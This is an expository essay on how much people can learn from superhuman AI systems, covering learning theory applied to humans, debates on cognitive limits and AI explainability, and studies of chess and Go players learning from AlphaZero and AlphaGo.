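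People who study can also see more examples than the few hundred that earlier calculations assumed. At one case a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, a person gets through 120,000 cases a year. At that rate, the 2.5 million examples that were enough for the easier form of three-part mushroom rules would take 21 years. That fits within a working life, although few people would do it. A smaller memory shortens the lesson that Juba and Williams's theorem guarantees, but the guarantee covers only consistent learners, and people are not consistent.

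### Measuring what people can learn

Zhu, Rogers and Gibson found a way to measure how rich a person's set of rules is without listing it, by asking people to learn labels that mean nothing. **Rademacher complexity** measures how well the rules in a class H can fit random labels on n cases:

$$R=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{f\in H}\left|\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i f(x_i)\right|\right]$$

Here each σᵢ is a coin toss, +1 or −1, and f(xᵢ) is the label that the rule f gives to case i. R is 2 if some rule always matches the coin tosses exactly. A learner with a high R can find a rule in anything, which is dangerous, because a good fit then says little about new cases. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in H satisfies

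$$\text{error on new cases}\le\text{error on studied cases}+\frac{R}{2}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Eighty students had three minutes to study either unfamiliar shapes or English words, each labeled A or B. They did not know that the labels were random. R was 1.76 for five words, which is close to the maximum, but about 0.67 for 40 words and only about 0.29 for 40 shapes. Guessing every label would give an R of about 0.25 on 40 items, because R also counts agreement by chance, so the students who studied 40 shapes had learned almost none of the labels.

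The students did better with words because they knew more about words. Coin tosses decided whether each word was labeled A or B, but students still found rules to help them remember the labels. One student, who had "grenade", "meadow" and "queen" as B and "skull" and "conflict" as A, made up a story in which a queen sits in a meadow *before* a grenade goes off and there are skulls *after* it. Others used rules such as whether the thing tastes good. Nine in ten of the students with five items reported some rule.

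The same talent misled people when there was a real rule to find. In a second experiment, with 40 other students, one rule put words of up to five letters in one group and longer words in the other. The five students who saw five examples labelled them all correctly, but then got between 26 and 69 percent of 100 new words wrong. One of them had decided that the rule was "things you can go inside". Students did much better with an easy rule that separated spiky shapes from smooth ones. The five who saw 40 examples of it got between 1 and 14 percent of new shapes wrong.

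The bound held for all 40 students, but for 22 of them it was above 100 percent, so it could not have failed. The method also assumes that everyone has the same set of rules and does not separate memory from learning, as its inventors acknowledge. Still, it allows a rare direct comparison between people and the theory. For a student who labelled all 40 studied shapes correctly, the bound on errors with new shapes is 34 percent. The two students who did this under the easy rule had actual error rates of 4 and 1 percent.

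People did so well there because the rule was one they readily think of. In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, Feldman tested which rules people readily think of. He measured a rule by its **Boolean complexity**, the number of times features are mentioned in the shortest formula for it that uses only "and", "or" and "not". The table gives four rules for which mushrooms are poisonous, based on whether they have a ring, white gills and scales. Each rule makes four of the eight possible kinds poisonous.

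| Poisonous if it has | Boolean complexity |
|---|---|
| a ring | 1 |
| both a ring and white gills, or neither | 4 |
| at most one of the three features | 6 |
| an odd number of the three features | 10 |

Psychologists had known since 1961 that people find rules of these forms harder in this order, but had no simple explanation. Feldman extended the test to 41 forms of rule with three or four features, using drawings of amoebas. He showed more than 200 participants every case with its label for 10 to 20 seconds and then asked them for the labels, so nobody had to guess about unseen cases. Performance fell steadily as complexity rose. People also did better when the group they had to learn was the smaller one. Together the two factors explained about half of the variation in the results, which is a lot for such a crude measure but leaves much of the difficulty unexplained.

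Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, found a similar effect of description length for categories in two dimensions. These results partly describe the inductive bias that people, like all learners, need. In the misunderstood lesson about ringed mushrooms, for instance, the learner found "at most one feature" simpler than "a ring". By Feldman's measure few people would, so a teacher who expects learners to think of the ring first will usually be right.

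People prefer short rules, so they learn better than a learner with no preferences when the true rule is short, and worse when it isn't. But a rule's length depends on the vocabulary used to write it. The rule "an odd number of these ten features are present" is short in English, but it has a complexity of at least 100 when written with only "and", "or" and "not". People learn words like "odd" from each other, and they also combine old concepts into new ones. Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008) describe a research tradition on such combinations, which studies rules like "large and red and round".

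The theory's learner has a fixed hypothesis class, while people can expand theirs, which is a clear advantage. Trimbach and Littman's piece-by-piece lessons imitate this a little, since each rule the program learned became a feature for the next. A new word that doubles the number of rules a person can consider requires only 69 more examples at 1 percent error. The difficulty is finding the right word, and a person may never find it from more examples of the old kind.

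### Examples that someone seems to have chosen

People read a great deal into a teacher's choice of examples, which neither the sample bounds nor the classical teaching dimension allows for. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe this with two equations that depend on each other:

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d\mid h)\propto P_{\text{learner}}(h\mid d)^{\alpha}$$
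$$P_{\text{learner}}(h\mid d)\propto P_{\text{teacher}}(d\mid h)\,P(h)$$

The teacher tends to choose examples d that will make the learner believe the true rule h, and the learner reasons backwards from that choice to infer the rule. The exponent α, which the paper sets to 1, controls how strongly the teacher favours the most helpful examples.

A learner who reasons about what a teacher left out can become nearly certain of something nobody said. For example, a child sees a toy squeak and thinks it equally likely that the toy does or doesn't also have a light. If it has a light, someone demonstrating at random would show only the squeak half the time, so a child who sees only the squeak should put the chance of no light at 2/3. A teacher who expects this inference and knows about the light would show the squeak alone only a quarter of the time. A child who understands that would raise the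 estimate to 4/5. Further rounds of the same reasoning give 6/7, then 8/9, and approach certainty.

In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues gave 85 preschoolers a toy that could squeak, light up, play notes and show a reversed reflection. Some children saw an adult say "I'm going to show you how my toy works" and make it squeak. They then found an average of 0.72 other functions out of three. Children who saw the adult set off the squeak as if by accident found 1.2, and those who saw no demonstration found 1.15. A fourth group got the same lesson as the first, but the adult then broke off and hurried away. These children kept looking and found 1.3, because an interrupted teacher might have had more to show.

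Adults draw similar conclusions. Shafto and colleagues asked students to teach the position of a hidden rectangle by marking points. Most of the points they marked inside the rectangle were near its corners, and nearly all of those they marked outside were close to its edge. Learners who believed a teacher had picked two points inside the rectangle drew it with those points near its corners, but learners who had picked the points themselves did not.

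In another experiment, people saw three lines and judged which other lengths belonged to the same category. They accepted the narrowest range when the experimenters had drawn the three lines at random but said that a teacher had selected them. A real teacher would have included a short line and a long one to mark the limits, so people mistook an accidental range for a deliberate one. A careless teacher misleads learners in the same way, because they draw a wrong conclusion from true examples by assuming that the teacher chose them carefully.

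With a careful teacher, the same habit lets people learn much faster than the classical bounds allow. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) studied how people teach text-matching patterns by example, and found that the examples come in clusters that make learning easier for anyone who accounts for the clustering. But the adults in *When teaching breaks down* failed, even though they chose high-quality examples and were confident that they had taught well, because they hadn't ruled out ideas that novices find plausible.

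Teachers who mislead are even harder to learn from. In rectangle games where the informant could mislead but not lie, people noticed that the informant was unhelpful but struggled to work out its strategy, even after they had practised deceiving others. Chatbot users face a version of this problem, because they may assume that an answer would mention any important exception, as a good teacher's would, without knowing whether anything in the system's training made that likely.

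### Feeling that one understands

A PAC learner's confidence comes from counting examples. People more often go by whether they feel they understand, and an experiment by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil shows how unreliable this is. As Gaviria and Corredor describe it, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them and answered a question that required knowing the mechanism. Their ratings fell by about half a standard deviation, an effect Rozenblit and Keil called the **illusion of explanatory depth**. It was larger for mechanisms than for capital cities, film plots or recipes.

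Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, replicated the basic result for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people. The fall in ratings is harder to interpret. Meyers (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, reports that explaining one thing also lowers people's ratings for an unrelated thing, so part of the fall may be a general loss of confidence. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, propose that the two ratings draw on different kinds of knowledge.

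Tests with right answers avoid this difficulty. *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change, nutrition, poverty* reports an international survey in which more than 70 percent of respondents said they could explain climate change. Only about 41 percent could pick the scientifically accepted definition and explanation when given three options for each.

People can think they understand something when they don't. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts work together. For example, someone who has paired a phone with a speaker knows how to connect them but may not know how the connection works. According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, people are also especially prone to overestimate what they have learned just after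 hearing an explanation.

Expertise only partly protects people from overestimating their understanding. Gaviria and Corredor cite evidence that graduates overestimate their ability to explain topics from their own degree, though not everyday devices. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, give the example of Isaac Newton, who in the 1690s correctly calculated which of three dice outcomes was the most probable. His explanation in words, however, would have given wrong answers for slightly different versions of the problem.

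Newton's explanation would have failed on new cases. Feeling that you understand a rule can't replace testing it on new cases, because a wrong rule that fits everything seen so far can feel just like the right one. The student who thought the words were "things you can go inside" had a perfect score until new words were introduced. People are weaker than the theory's learner in this respect, but the problem is easy to address wherever someone can supply new cases and their answers.

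### Many learners instead of one

Keil (2010) points out in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* that scientists may not be so different from laypeople, whose explanations are coarse and full of gaps. He argues that science still works because scientists learn to draw on what others understand. Most theorems about learning describe a single learner, so they can badly underestimate what a whole field can learn.

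For some rules, a group can pool its work almost perfectly. With thirty features, 3,596 random mushrooms were enough to learn a rule like "ring and white gills" with 1 percent error. Twelve people can each look at 300 mushrooms and strike out the conditions that their own poisonous ones don't meet. Then they keep only the conditions that remain on all twelve lists. This gives them exactly the rule that one person would have reached after seeing all 3,600. Each person has to report only sixty yes-or-no entries and doesn't need to see the others' mushrooms.

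This works because the striking-out method splits into independent parts with short summaries. Other tasks give a group less of an advantage. If a million people divided up the search for a secret number of 1,000 binary digits, each would still have to search through the possible combinations of 980 digits.

A group can also know things that none of its members knows. Each specialist learns one part and relies on colleagues for the rest, so each needs to judge whom to trust. Keil (2003) says in *Folkscience* that people have some ability to do this, and that it is one of the ways they make up for their own shallow knowledge. Relying on each other this way lets researchers in a field collectively learn far more from a machine than any one of them could, as long as the subject divides into parts that people can learn separately.

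Gaviria and Corredor report that people overestimate their understanding of a topic more when they think others in their community understand it well. Shiffrin and colleagues describe an illusion of completeness, in which people admit that they don't fully understand something but believe that the best experts do. If every specialist in a field assumes this about the others, they can all believe that someone in the field understands a result when none of them could apply it to a new case.

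## Whether some ideas are beyond any human

Some thinkers hold that some truths are beyond any human brain, even with the best teacher. Dividing a field's work among specialists would not remove this limit, because every specialist has a human brain. If these thinkers are right, a machine might know things that people could at best check or take on trust.

### The case for a fixed limit

In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, the linguist Noam Chomsky (2014) argues that some ideas must be beyond humans, because humans are animals and other animals have such limits. Rats can learn quite complicated mazes, but nobody will ever train one to run a maze in which it must turn right at every prime number, because rats lack the concept. In *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension*, he asks whether people who expect no such limit for humans think we are "some kind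 of angels". The genes that let us grow arms and legs also stop us from growing wings, and he expects that whatever makes the mind good at some theories likewise puts others out of reach. He calls the questions that people are equipped to answer "problems" and the rest "mysteries", and which questions fall into each group differs between species.

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn calls a mind **cognitively closed** to a theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot produce an understanding of that theory. He imagines a mind that can form only ideas copied from what it has perceived. It would never arrive at the concept of an atom, so it would be closed to any science that relies on atoms. It might still notice that iron rusts and wonder why. Atoms would still exist, and rusting would have a natural explanation that this mind could not understand.

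McGinn thinks that how brains produce consciousness is beyond human understanding. He admits that a long history of failure is suggestive but proves little, and that John Locke seems to have been wrong to think the true science of matter was forever beyond us. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, a 2017 reply to McGinn, objects that being unable to make sense of an answer does not mean being unable to represent it at all.

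Isaac Newton thought it absurd that one body could pull on another across empty space, yet he wrote down the law that describes this pull. Chomsky concludes from this history that science lowered its aims, from making sense of the world to finding theories we can make sense of. That may be so, but anyone who can use Newton's law to work out the orbit of a new comet has absorbed it, even if it still feels odd.

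### Explanations that are too long or too complex

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) argues that some decisions by advanced AI systems have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. He also argues that, for some decisions, no human could completely understand any accurate explanation. His argument does not require that humans lack a particular concept.

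His example is a network that approves or refuses mortgages based on a hundred facts about the applicant. A printout of all hundred facts and all the network's weights would be accurate but useless. An explanation citing the two most important facts would be clear, but the other 98 also contributed, and the two alone might have led to the opposite decision.

Yampolskiy argues that the problem is unavoidable by comparing explanation to compressing a file without losing information. No method can shorten every file, because there are fewer short files than long ones. But this shows only that some files can't be shortened, and an AI system's decisions need not be like those files. He also cites Kurt Gödel's theorem that some true mathematical statements have no proof, and matches decisions to statements and explanations to proofs. As he says, the matching need not preserve what the decisions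 mean, so it is hard to see how the theorem applies to a decision about a mortgage.

The demand for complete accuracy also confuses why a system made a decision with why the decision is good. Yampolskiy mentions a chess program that justifies a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in twelve moves. That line of play fully explains why the move is good without including any of the program's weights. A person could therefore learn chess from the program without its weights, but would probably need the mortgage network's weights to find out whether that network is biased.

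### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, denies in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* that any ideas are beyond human understanding. An online discussion, *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, reproduces his answer to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond us as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch says that if we lack only speed and memory, we can add them with computers, as we long have with pencil and paper. If we lack something that more hardware can't supply, he argues, then part of the world has no explanation, and he considers believing this tantamount to believing in the supernatural. He therefore regards people as universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. *Book Review*, a summary of the book, quotes his prediction that artificial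 scientists will never use ideas that people are "inherently incapable of understanding".

The part about speed and memory relies on a solid result. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory, and a patient person with written rules and paper can do the same. Chomsky replies to Deutsch that infinite doesn't mean limitless, since the infinitely many whole numbers don't include the fractions between them. That is correct, but it doesn't count against this part of the argument, because a universal computer can do everything that any other computer can.

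The part about the supernatural is much weaker. As McGinn points out, a theory that people can't grasp could be ordinary science to a mind built differently. Believing in such a theory need not be arbitrary either, because a machine could use it to make predictions that people couldn't make but could check.

### Running a program and understanding it

A language model with 100 billion weights needs roughly one multiplication per weight for each fragment of a word it produces. A person doing this by hand, at one multiplication a second, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need nearly 14,000 years to produce the first fragment. Deutsch accepts that time limits people in this way. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that some problems about finding the shortest route would take longer to solve than the universe will last.

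Unlimited time wouldn't help much. The philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, in a room with a rulebook that lets them answer Chinese notes with sensible Chinese replies. Searle wanted to show that computers don't understand anything, which many people dispute. Perhaps the person, the rulebook and the paper together do understand Chinese, but the person still can't use Chinese outside the room.

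One participant in the online discussion makes a similar point with the Ackermann function, whose values soon become too large to write out. Calculating one step by step, even with endless time and paper, would do little to help a person understand the result. A student can also understand why the function grows so fast without calculating any of its large values.

Deutsch could answer that the extra hardware should be added to the brain rather than kept outside it. Another participant grants that a person whose brain was gradually extended might come to understand anything, but doubts that this person could then explain it to their earlier self. In the interview with Patel in *David Deutsch*, Deutsch guesses that even an ape could run a human mind if someone made intricate enough changes to its neurons. If "can understand" covers what a brain could do after such changes, then it oddly follows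 that apes can understand quantum theory, and we can't infer from Deutsch's claim what people can learn with the brains they have.

Patel also said, citing a literacy survey, that more than one in five American adults struggle with tasks like finding the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether they could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said yes, and attributed the difference to culture and to what people want to learn, except where there is brain damage. He may be right about many of them. But if every failure to learn something is attributed to culture or to not wanting to learn it enough, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the idea that people are universal explainers.

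### The gap above and the gap below

The comparison with rats has its own weakness, because it assumes that the gap between a machine and us would be like the gap between us and rats. Unlike rats, people have language, so they can be told a rule they have never considered. Most of us learned about prime numbers this way rather than discovering them ourselves.

The comparison also leaves out the explainer's skill. People can get a dog to understand a few of their wishes, which is more than a fish could do, so a far more capable system might be far better at explaining itself to us. But a dog that learns to sit and fetch still never learns what a mortgage is, so some ideas might stay beyond us however well the system explains them. Both conclusions extrapolate from very few species, so neither is well supported.

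Claims that something is forever beyond science have usually turned out to be wrong. If Anyone Builds It's *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* gives the example of Lord Kelvin, one of the leading physicists of his time, who in 1903 still thought that life needed a "vital principle" beyond physics and chemistry. This record seems to favour optimists, but it is biased because people can see when a supposed mystery has been solved but can't confirm that an unsolved one is permanent.

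### Measuring understanding by prediction

One can measure understanding by degree, as how much better a person predicts after an explanation than before it. Much of this dispute instead treats understanding as something people either have or lack.

Suppose a machine gives every possible future a score and prefers those with higher scores. A person reads descriptions of twenty futures and predicts which future the machine prefers in each of the 190 pairs. Someone who knows nothing about the machine's goals would get about 95 right by guessing. The machine then explains which considerations matter most to the score, and the person tries again with twenty new futures.

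If the score is the sum of many small, independent considerations, and the explanation covers those behind a share s of its variation, a person who applies the explanation correctly will get about this fraction of pairs right:

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin\sqrt{s}}{\pi}$$

| Share of the variation that the explanation covers | Pairs right |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| A tenth | 60% |
| Half | 75% |
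| Nine tenths | 90% |

So a person can gain a lot from an explanation that leaves out most of the machine's reasons. A chimpanzee would presumably stay at 50 percent whatever anyone did. If a person also stayed at 50 percent after every explanation anyone could devise, that would be real evidence of cognitive closure, though one failed explanation would show only that a better one was needed.

The test should include a second group who see some of the machine's rankings but get no explanation, because people can also pick up a pattern from examples. A high score shows that a person can predict the machine's preferences, not that those preferences are good. A test with twenty futures will also probably miss a preference that matters in only one future out of a thousand. Yampolskiy writes that there is a "huge difference between understanding something and almost understanding it". He is right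 about rare disasters, because a person could predict the machine's preference in 90 percent of pairs and still be wrong about the one disastrous future.

### When there is no short explanation

How much of a machine's knowledge an explanation can cover also depends on the subject. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* contrasts fire with last week's winning lottery numbers. Fire burns in much the same way in many places, which suggested, long before chemistry, that it had a compact explanation. The lottery numbers have no such pattern, so people can only write them down.

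Computer scientists measure how briefly a rule can be stated by its **Kolmogorov complexity**, the length in binary digits of the shortest program that computes it. The choice of programming language hardly matters for long programs, because a translator between languages adds only a fixed length. A rule has no short explanation if its shortest program is about as long as a full list of its answers.

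In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) uses this measure to prove that any explanation significantly simpler than a system must differ from it on at least one input. If the explanation matched the system on every input, it would itself be a program for the system, so the system would be simpler than assumed. The difference may be harmless if it occurs in only one case in a billion. Rao also shows that explanations can be much simpler if they only have to hold in a limited region.

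For some rules even a rough explanation has to be long. Suppose again that coin tosses decide which of the 1,024 kinds of mushroom are poisonous. A program that gets at least 90 percent of the kinds right does so for fewer than 2⁴⁸⁰ of the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible lists of labels, and there are fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ programs of at most k digits. Between them, such programs can therefore serve only a share

$$\frac{2^{k+1}\cdot 2^{480}}{2^{1024}}=2^{k-543}$$

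of all the lists. So for all but one list in a thousand, an explanation that is right about 90 percent of the kinds takes more than 530 binary digits. Getting 75 percent right still takes more than 180. Such a list contains no insight for people to miss.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, apply the idea to systems that produce text or images. Suppose an explanation is complete enough for a computer to work out from it how likely the system is to give each answer to a question x. Then for any answer y, leaving out some small terms,

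$$\log_2\frac{1}{Q(y\mid x)}+\text{length of explanation}\ \ge\ C(y\mid x)$$

Here Q(y|x) is the probability that the system gives the answer y, and C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. The first term is the number of digits that someone who has the explanation needs to pick out y, and it is small when the system gives the right answer a high probability. The explanation and those digits together form a program for y, so their total length can't be less than C(y|x). A system that gives high probability to right answers that are complicated must therefore have a long explanation.

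The theorem requires little of explanations for short answers. C(y|x) can hardly exceed the length of the answer, because a program can simply contain the answer. For a yes-or-no decision the bound is trivial, and for a one-page reply it never requires an explanation much longer than a page. The bound becomes demanding when one explanation has to cover thousands of unrelated answers, which can be treated as a single long answer. Suzuki and Wang conclude that people should give up on complete faithfulness and explain the parts that matter for the purpose at hand.

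A short program can also be useless to a person. A program that plays perfect chess would fit on a few pages, since it only has to try every continuation to the end of the game, but it would take far too long to finish. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, as Suzuki and Wang acknowledge. It is also impossible to compute in general, so a long search that finds no short explanation doesn't prove that none exists. For example, the beginner who considers only lists of required features can't tell the odd-number rule from coin tosses.

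Most subjects contain some questions with short answers and some without. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* suggests that a language model may have no complete short description, because the machinery behind a single behaviour could be in a thousand places, but that people may still find general principles of intelligence. It compares this to a burning log. Chemists know what fire is, but nobody may ever predict which fragment will be the first ember to float away. In medicine, a paragraph may be enough to explain how a drug acts on the body, while which patients it will help may depend on thousands of small differences between them. A doctor could learn the paragraph and a rough rule about the patients, but would have to ask the AI about the rest.

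## What people have learned from superhuman systems

Board games offer some of the best measurements of how much people can learn from a machine that outperforms them. Chess and Go programs have played better than every human for years, and anyone can use one to score a person's moves before and after a lesson.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to world champions

AlphaZero learned chess purely by playing against itself, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that researchers can read many human chess concepts from its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human play lacks and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The queen move to c1, from the study's 2023 preprint, illustrates one of these concepts.

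AlphaZero's network turns each position into thousands of numbers, called activations. The program also searches ahead, settles on a best line of play and rejects others. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a list of weights v, one for each activation in some layer of the network. The weighted sum of the activations measures how strongly the concept is present. To find a concept behind a plan, they looked for weights that give the best line a higher sum than a rejected line at every move t:

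$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-}\quad\text{for all } t\le T$$

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the best line and the rejected line. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the total size of the weights, pushes most of them to zero, so the concept depends on few activations. The inequality needs some margin, because otherwise setting every weight to zero would satisfy it. Suppose there were only three activations. In the best line they went from (2, 1, 0) to (3, 1, 1), and in the rejected line they went from (1, 1, 0) to (1, 2, 1). The weights (1, 0, 0) would satisfy the inequality, because they give sums of 2 and 3 for the best line and 1 and 1 for the rejected line. The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that aim to prevent something.

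Many of the lists they found this way fitted only one position. To remove these, the researchers tested whether a second network could learn each concept from examples. They collected other positions in which the same weights favoured AlphaZero's chosen line, trained the second network on some of them and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. The second network was an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the finished program's move in fewer than 20 percent of these positions. For the concepts that Schut and colleagues display, it learned faster from these examples than from random positions out of AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of examples improved it as much as 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training would have.

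The second filter was for novelty. The researchers recorded the activations for positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, and extracted k basic directions from each collection. They then measured how badly each set of directions reproduced the concept's weights:

$$\text{novelty}(v)=\text{error}_{\text{human}}(v,k)-\text{error}_{\text{AlphaZero}}(v,k)$$

A concept passed only if AlphaZero's directions did better for every k tested, and 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts failed. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both. Calling these concepts "novel" is a modest claim, because in one of the two layers searched, the grandmasters' positions spanned 7,857 dimensions and AlphaZero's 8,269, only about 5 percent more. A concept could also pass because grandmasters know the idea but rarely get to play it.

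Each grandmaster first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named the concepts or explained them in words. Each grandmaster saw 36 to 48 puzzles, counting the repeats.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Reported gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
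| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 6 (the counts give 9) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero plays it to g5 first, provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and only then retreats to e3. The pawn move weakens the shelter of Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Without the pawn on h6, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear exactly what the concept's puzzles have in common, so the grandmaster may have learned something that nobody can yet describe.

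### How much the chess study shows

Together the four solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. If the puzzles were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in fifty. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. With results this mixed, it can't be much below 0.3. The gain is probably still real, but it is less than three standard errors from zero, rather than the seven implied by the reported figures.

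The cause of the gain is harder to establish. When the researchers taught the student network, they ran a comparison with random positions to separate learning a concept from practising with a stronger teacher. They ran no such comparison for the grandmasters, who may simply have noticed that the answers in this study tended to be strange, quiet moves and started looking for those. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that players at this level look for non-obvious moves anyway. But the champion who solved none of the first 12 puzzles was evidently not finding AlphaZero's kind of move, and noticing that odd moves tended to be correct could explain part of the jump to five. Having a second group of grandmasters study random positions from AlphaZero's games would help settle the question.

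The study was also small, and each grandmaster was given different concepts, so differences between their results could come from the puzzles as much as from the players. The study counted a puzzle as solved if the grandmaster's answer matched AlphaZero's. It ended with the last puzzles, so it doesn't show whether the grandmasters remembered the ideas a month later or used them in a game.

The people also saw only concepts that a student network had already learned from a small set of examples. The result supports the claim that people can learn some of AlphaZero's knowledge, but it doesn't show how much. Much of the discarded 97.6 percent was probably noise, but some of it may have been real concepts that a person would grasp and the student network did not, or that need a longer lesson. The search would also have missed any concept that AlphaZero doesn't store as a simple weighted sum.

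### Go since AlphaGo

In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its 37th move in the second game became famous. The move was a "shoulder hit", a diagonal approach to an opponent's stone, on the fifth line from the edge, and AlphaGo estimated that a human would play it one time in 10,000. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) reproduces an account by David Silver, who was with the AlphaGo team at the match. Silver says players learn from a young age that a shoulder hit belongs on the third or fourth line. He also describes how the successor program, AlphaGo Zero, rediscovered the standard human corner patterns during 40 days of self-play and then replaced some of them with its own. Professionals now study the new patterns and play them in top competitions.

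Go players can easily copy a new corner pattern from a diagram, but it is less clear whether those who do have become stronger. Shin and colleagues tried to measure this in a 2023 study of 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each position, a superhuman program estimated the player's chance of winning after the move played and after the program's preferred move. If the estimates were 49 and 52 percent, the human move was three percentage points worse. By this measure, professionals made better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that had not appeared in any earlier game, and those new moves became associated with better decisions.

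*Computers and chess masters*, a review, describes similar findings by Choi and colleagues. Move quality stayed roughly level until early 2017, when a strong free program came out. Move quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and in less than two years it levelled off about two percentage points above its earlier level. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

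Korean military service provides good, though not decisive, evidence that the new programs caused players' moves to improve after 2017. According to the same review, players in the army had no access to the programs and did not improve significantly, while players with access did. However, army life may leave less time for practice of any kind, and a small group can improve without the change reaching statistical significance.

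Memorised openings are a harder problem. Games open in a limited number of patterns, so a player can memorise a program's replies. This raises the measured quality of the player's moves but doesn't help in positions they haven't studied, so it would barely count as absorbing under the definition used here. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched the choices of a program like AlphaGo Zero much more often since 2017, and suggests that people copy the AI's solutions and keep using them. The new moves in Shin and colleagues' result can't have been copied from earlier human games, which seems to count against memorisation, but a player could have found them with a program before the game. The game record doesn't show whether a move was prepared or thought of during play. The best test would be the quality of moves late in the game,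 in positions that neither player could have prepared.

TuesdayBornWhale, a competitive player who regularly reviews games with AI, reads Shin and colleagues' data as showing a minimal effect on human performance (*Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, 2025). The remaining gap between humans and AI gives this view some support. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human has reached an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. Based on these ratings, a human rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero.

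The army comparison suggests that the programs helped, but the ratings suggest that they closed only a small part of the gap. This could happen if people learned the ideas that are easy to show, such as corner patterns, while much of the machine's remaining advantage comes from calculation.

### Explanations in words

The four champions had to work out the idea behind each move themselves. A more direct approach is to have the system explain its moves. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) describes LoGos, a language model that recommends Go moves and gives reasons for them in words. During training, its developers did not reward it for using Go terms correctly, because they knew of no language model that could judge this. An expert would have said that one move cut Black's connection in the lower right, but LoGos wrote that it neutralised Black's offensive and gave White a solid base there. This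 explanation gives a learner little to use in the next game, though it is not exactly wrong.

*Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) tested a fine-tuned version of LoGos by changing the stones in a small area and checking whether the terms it used changed to match. They often did not, and errors were more common with larger groups of stones. The model could usually tell when a move was clearly inferior, but struggled to assess the strategic value of an *atari*, a threat to capture stones on the next turn. A player may do well by copying such a model's moves but pick up mistakes from its explanations, because the reason given for a good move can still be wrong.

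Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, found a way to test the reasons themselves. They take a position where one move keeps a modest advantage and another loses it, and let a chess engine play on from both. They show a language model four positions that followed the good move and four that followed the weaker one, and ask for a feature that tells them apart. A shallow answer, such as "Black has a pawn on d6", can fit all eight by accident. The researchers therefore try the feature on 24 new positions of three kinds:

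- eight in which the player chose the good move and kept the advantage
- eight in which the player chose the weaker move
- eight in which the player chose the good move but threw the advantage away later

The score is the lowest of the three accuracies. The pawn on d6 fails because it is still there after the advantage has gone.

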